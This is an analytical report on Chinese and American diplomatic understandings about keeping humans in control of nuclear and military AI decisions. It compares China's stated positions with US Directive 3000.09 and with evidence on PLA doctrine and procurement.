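A document can bind states whatever it is called. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the International Court of Justice held that even a joint press communiqué can be an international agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances. It then found that the communiqué in that case, which the Greek and Turkish prime ministers issued after meeting in Brussels, did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute to the Court.

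The Court reached the opposite result in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). The two countries' foreign ministers had signed meeting minutes that listed what they had agreed. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to make a legally binding agreement, but the Court held him to the text he had signed.

The Lima statement is further from a treaty than either document. The leaders signed nothing, and each government published its own account. When they "affirmed the need" for human control, they were giving an opinion about what is necessary more than accepting a duty. The same wording makes it hard to treat Xi's part as a binding unilateral declaration, although he had the authority to make one.

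The Lima agreement is nevertheless a political commitment. Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments made that public. If the United States learned that China had handed that decision to a machine, it could accuse Xi of breaking his word. China's 2021 position paper alone would not have given it grounds to do so.

The Shenzhen understanding has a weaker claim to be a Chinese commitment, because Bessent could not commit China and China's readout does not contain the promise he described. If the PLA launched a large operation without any human involvement, Washington would object that Xi had agreed otherwise, and Beijing could point to its readout. A sentence from China's Foreign Ministry confirming the military part would settle the matter. Until then, the understanding is best treated as a political commitment that the United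 States has reported but China has not confirmed.

### Can such an understanding outlast a president?

Unlike a treaty, a political commitment does not bind a leader's successors, and Biden left office about nine weeks after the Lima meeting.

The evidence from the American side is mixed. In 2025 the Trump administration voted against the UN resolution that quoted the Lima sentence with approval. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to a general dislike of international controls on AI. The American delegation said another resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime". A government can oppose such a regime and still keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, so the vote was not a withdrawal from Lima. The resolution that quoted the Lima sentence also credits the broader 2022 wording to France and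 Britain alone, although the United States had joined them in it.

However, Bessent's statement that people must be involved in all major military actions implies that the Trump administration has accepted at least part of what Biden agreed, because a nuclear strike is a major military action on any definition.

China has had the same leader since the Lima understanding, which it seems to regard as still in force. In October 2026 CCTV News listed the understanding among Chinese and American steps on AI, between the first official dialogue and the Beijing summit. A state broadcaster would be very unlikely to have included it if Beijing had wanted it forgotten.

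The principle of human control survived the change of US president better than the talks in which officials might have worked out what it meant. China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Xi and Biden met near San Francisco in 2023, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CCTV News mentions no second session before Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI.

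### Could anyone tell if China broke its word?

Other countries probably cannot verify the promise in the Lima sentence. Satellites can count China's missile silos but cannot show whether a person or a machine would order a launch. Only a few people in any country know exactly how it would authorise a nuclear strike, and governments guard this knowledge because an enemy could use it to block or forge an order. An inspector who saw the relevant software would learn too much, so no nuclear power is likely to allow it. The promise also concerns a decision to use nuclear weapons, which everyone hopes will never be made.

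The Lima sentence falls short of a concrete obligation because outsiders cannot judge whether China is complying. It does bind both China and the United States, and what it rules out is fairly clear.

Some related steps would be easier to check. China could publish a policy of the kind the General Assembly asked for, naming the points in the chain at which a person must approve a machine's output. Foreign experts could not confirm that the PLA followed the policy, but they could see whether it existed, whether it covered warning as well as decision, and whether later versions weakened it. The two governments could also use their AI dialogue to compare what each means by "human control", and use the incident channel to report any false alarm that affected the other.

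Compliance with Bessent's version would be somewhat easier to check after the event, because large operations leave evidence. Orders have times and signatures, and captured equipment or intercepted messages might show whether an officer approved an attack. But China would still hold most of that evidence, and almost any signature would satisfy the understanding, because it requires only that a person be "involved".

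### Symbol or first step?

It is easy to argue that these understandings are symbolic. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, so at Lima both leaders gave up something neither wanted. The Lima sentence leaves out the likely uses of AI in nuclear command, such as warning and advice, and nobody can verify it. Two years later, neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese readout from Shenzhen extends it to those uses, and the Shenzhen understanding may not exist in the form Bessent described.

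Others see the diplomacy as a beginning. Sullivan called the Lima agreement an important first step towards managing a long-term strategic risk, NHPR reported. The agreement brought China to speak about the control of its nuclear weapons after it had refused nuclear talks for a period, and the General Assembly could then cite it as an example to other states. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the 2026 emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management could make stability between China and the United States more durable than personal diplomacy alone could.

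A statement from Xi is also useful to Chinese officials, who seldom discuss nuclear matters with foreigners on their own initiative but can refer to what he has already agreed. In the Shenzhen readout, Xi says that the key is to act on the leaders' understandings and that the two countries' teams must keep up. An American negotiator could ask what acting on the Lima understanding would involve, and a Chinese official would find it harder to reply that the subject was closed.

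The second view is more persuasive for Lima, if "first step" is taken literally. The sentence gives negotiators an agreed point from which to ask about the rest of the launch chain. Its value depends on whether they do, and the silence between the dialogue's 2024 session and the May 2026 agreement suggests that for a long time they did not. It is too early to say whether Shenzhen was a step at all, because the two governments have not published the same thing.

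The action plan that Trump and Xi agreed to write in Shenzhen would be the obvious place for a common text. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they include human control in the plan, they would need to define "major" and replace "involved" with "in control". If the wording stays "involved", the PLA could keep the promise with just an officer's signature.

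## Do China's own military rules and weapons programmes follow these positions?

The PLA's own rules determine whether an attack needs an officer's signature. The PLA takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, so a Foreign Ministry position paper affects soldiers only if the Commission or one of its departments turns it into a regulation, an equipment standard or a training manual.

No public evidence shows that China's military rules and weapons programmes follow its diplomatic positions on military AI. No published PLA rule seems to require any of the main safeguards China recommended to all countries in 2021, such as human control, a way to stop a weapon, tiered regulation or operator training.

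Unpublished rules may well exist. Outsiders often learn about PLA regulations only from summaries in *PLA Daily*, the Commission's newspaper. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, for example, cites the newspaper for new regulations on military theory. A requirement for a stop command could be in a secret equipment standard or in the contract for a single drone. Like every army, the PLA must also have rules about who may fire which weapons. But outsiders cannot tell whether those rules match what Chinese diplomats recommend.

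### Civilian AI rules do not fill the gap

China's published civilian rules on AI and data largely exclude the armed forces. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to systems the PLA builds for its own use.

A newer rule on ethics reviews might apply to some of the PLA's suppliers. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, required companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to set up ethics committees or pay someone else to do the reviews. The government released a final trial version in April 2026. Reviewers must confirm that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order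 led by the Communist Party. The first test makes little sense for a weapon, and a university committee has no say over when a commander approves a strike.

China has no general AI law either. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang, Yang and other legal scholars, would make developers, providers and users liable for some kinds of misuse, but China has not enacted it.

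### What a published rule looks like

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an order to the department's own staff. It covers many of the subjects in China's 2021 position paper.

| Subject | What China recommended to all countries in 2021 | What the directive requires of the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Keep relevant weapon systems under human control | Design weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
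| Stopping a weapon | Make efforts to ensure that people can suspend it at any time | Give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Limits on an attack | Nothing | Keep to the time and area that the commander intended, or else end the attack or ask an operator |
| Tiers | Regulate military AI by tier and category | Send some autonomous weapons to senior officials for approval and exempt others |
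| Training | Train operators | Certify that operators have had training |
| Testing | Keep making AI more secure and reliable | Test hardware and software in realistic conditions, and test again after changes |

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The department exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised guns that protect a ship or base by shooting down incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

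Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if it attacks individual targets or a particular group that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks. A drone that searches for and attacks any enemy radar of a certain model is autonomous, because its operator has selected only a type of target, so it would need both approvals. China's proposed ban would not cover such a drone, and China has not published the procedure the PLA would use to approve one.

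The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Its phrase "appropriate" human judgement is about as open to interpretation as the "necessary" human-machine interaction that China recommends. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The department can also rewrite the directive. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum required it to issue an update within 90 days and review the text every year after that, which is the policy's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgement. The title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* indicates that a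 Senate committee has since approved its own rules.

The 90 days ran out in early September. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the senior review in the present tense and a revision as one proposed remedy, so the Pentagon had probably not yet replaced the 2023 text. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

Outsiders can read the Pentagon's directive but seldom see how officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little on the subject. The directive is not a promise to other countries, so China could not complain of a broken commitment if the Pentagon scrapped it. Its main advantage is that people can notice when it changes. Gallego could name the protections he feared losing because he had read them, which nobody outside the PLA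 can do for a Chinese rule.

The United States has also reviewed the legality of its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy, according to Wood and Hamilton, although it never joined the protocol that requires China to conduct such reviews.

### What the PLA tells its officers

China's military press gives the clearest view of how the PLA discusses human control at home. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and searched about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim found 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025 that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

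Part of that increase reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI. The number of articles mentioning AI, uncrewed systems or "intelligentization" rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. But the share of those articles that asserted the commander's authority also rose, from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim counted articles by keyword and did not classify each one by hand, so the figures show how often certain phrases appear and are weaker evidence of what each writer argued.

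The articles consistently allow AI to sort sensor data and draft options but leave decisions to a commander. One writer argued in 2025 that AI cannot settle who holds command, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Chinese diplomats made nearly the same point to the UN that year.

Commanders can keep the final decision without approving every shot. *PLA Daily* writers also describe a progression from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop", in which commanders grant limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* describes an older article that treated "human in the loop" as only an intermediate stage in the command of autonomous weapons.

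Speed is the main reason to expect a move beyond that stage. Suppose 300 drones each find one target a minute. A single officer who had to approve every strike would have a fifth of a second for each. Fifty officers would have ten seconds per strike, which would be enough only if every radio link worked and each officer could understand the picture in that time. An army that wanted to use the whole swarm would be tempted to set limits beforehand and let the software choose targets within them. *PLA Daily* could still describe the commander as having the final say, so the army could arrive at the same weapon whether it set out to keep commanders in charge or to fight at machine speed.

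A second pressure on commanders comes from China's leadership. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only Xi and one other member remained on the commission, which normally has seven. Lim discusses this alongside a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul. They argued that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may therefore want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for that idea in *PLA Daily*.

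If the leaders rely on AI in this way, its advice may be poor. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate when they report their units' readiness, and software that helps commanders make decisions may draw on those reports. A commander could then approve every order in person and still be acting on false information. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discussed both AI and data integrity, but none that mentioned this danger.

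Everything in *PLA Daily* has official authorisation. In Lim's view, the articles therefore show what the PLA has repeatedly endorsed, though not what individual officers believe. The articles are not orders, and they don't specify which rank must approve which kind of attack, as a weapons crew would need to know.

### What the PLA is buying and testing

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests. According to Lim, they found that the PLA was prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations, tracking underwater objects and decision support, and judged that it was further along than most observers assume.

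Public demonstrations provide a little more evidence. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced that it had flown a swarm of 119 small fixed-wing drones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. The table pairs each example with the Chinese position that comes closest to restricting it.

| Programme | Closest Chinese position | Would it forbid the programme? |
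|---|---|---|
| AI that finds or recommends targets | Keep relevant weapon systems under human control | No, if people supervise the weapon and can stop it |
| Decision support for commanders | People remain finally responsible | No, if a commander makes the decision |
| AI for cyber operations | Military AI must comply with humanitarian law | No, though particular attacks could be unlawful |
| AI that tracks objects under water | Refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" | No, because the clause sets no limit |
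| Drone swarms | Prohibit weapons with all five "unacceptable" characteristics | No, unless the swarm also learns, kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped |
| Uncrewed vehicles shown at the parade | The same | Very unlikely, though a parade reveals little about software |

Underwater tracking could matter most for nuclear stability, even though a tracking system is not a weapon. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find and destroy. If AI could reliably find an opponent's submarines, that opponent would be less confident that it could retaliate and would have more reason to fire early. In its 2021 paper, China warned against this kind of miscalculation but did not name any technology to avoid.

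China has not confirmed the understanding that Bessent described, and only the broadest version of it would rule out a swarm of drones that choose their own targets.

The evidence has large gaps. A procurement request shows what a military unit wanted, but not whether the supplier delivered it or whether it works. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders lack the systematic and reliable information needed to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. The 2017 flight showed that many drones could fly together, but not that they could find and attack targets.

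Procurement documents could still help show whether China's diplomatic positions have influenced the PLA, because they set out what a supplier's system must do. If specifications for armed drones regularly required a stop command or a record of who approved each attack, that would be good evidence that engineers were working to something like the 2021 recommendations, though it would not show that commanders used those features in war.

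None of these programmes clearly contradicts China's diplomatic positions, mainly because the positions forbid so little.

### Why have the positions not become public rules?

China may want to restrain its rivals without restraining itself, which is how Kania read its 2018 support for a ban. The defence ministry's statement of March 2026 also fits her reading. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the ministry's spokesman was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, says the ban China supports is narrow and leaves out many of the autonomous capabilities China is developing.

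This evidence shows who benefits from vague wording but not why officials chose it. Diplomats also write vaguely when their own military has not cleared them to say more. The wording has also done very little to restrain the United States. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone projects under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

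Chinese leaders may also be genuinely worried about losing control of their weapons. The best evidence is what the PLA publishes for its own officers, because it isn't written mainly for foreign governments. Lim counted about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that linked AI to the quality or management of its training data. Some of these articles included warnings that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Yuan (2026) describes a Chinese debate about the risks and benefits of military AI, including its use with nuclear weapons.

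But a government can worry about control without worrying much about civilians. A drone that ignores orders threatens Xi's authority over the PLA even if it harms nobody. The natural remedies, secure radio links and a stop command, would not help the drone tell a bus from a troop carrier. When *PLA Daily* articles defend the commander's role, they mention battlefield command over 20 times as often as party control, but Lim cautions that the two overlap in the Chinese system. Real concern about control would also give the PLA a good reason to write internal rules. That makes unpublished rules more likely, but it does not explain why China would keep them secret.

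Poor coordination could explain a gap between what diplomats recommend and what soldiers must do. The Foreign Ministry cannot give the PLA orders, and the vacancies on the Central Military Commission may have made new regulations harder to agree. But four years passed between the 2021 position paper and the investigations of January 2026, so the vacancies cannot be the main cause of the gap.

The defence ministry also uses the diplomats' language. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* shows that its spokesman cited their position papers in November 2023, so someone is evidently coordinating the wording. But the ministry is largely the PLA's public face, and a spokesman can repeat a phrase that no weapons engineer has been told to follow. Weak coordination between the diplomats and the military therefore doesn't explain China's public statements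 well, though it may still explain why the rules are missing.

The last explanation is that China is cautious, as great powers usually are, and does not want to accept limits that the United States might escape. Both the 2025 white paper and China's speech in A Coruña tied its development of military AI to global trends. The American command gives the PLA another reason to avoid committing itself to limits.

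This explanation fits almost everything China has done, but that is partly a weakness, because it would also have fitted many other choices. It doesn't explain why the United States, which has the same reasons for caution, has published its directive since 2012. The PLA's general secrecy is probably part of the reason. Congress, the press and American companies can also publicly pressure the Pentagon, and nobody in China can do the same to the PLA.

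Caution towards the United States best explains why China promises so little about its own weapons. Real concern about control better explains why *PLA Daily* keeps returning to the commander's authority, even though it has no foreign rival to embarrass there. A government could have both motives, and it would then behave much as China has, talking about human control at home and abroad while still building the weapons and keeping any rules for their use to itself.

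The American directive shows that a government can publish the outline of its approval process without revealing how a weapon works. If the PLA already has similar rules, publishing an outline would do it little harm and would make Beijing's criticism of Washington more credible. The longer China declines to publish one, the more likely it is that the rules do not exist or that they allow more than its diplomats want to defend.
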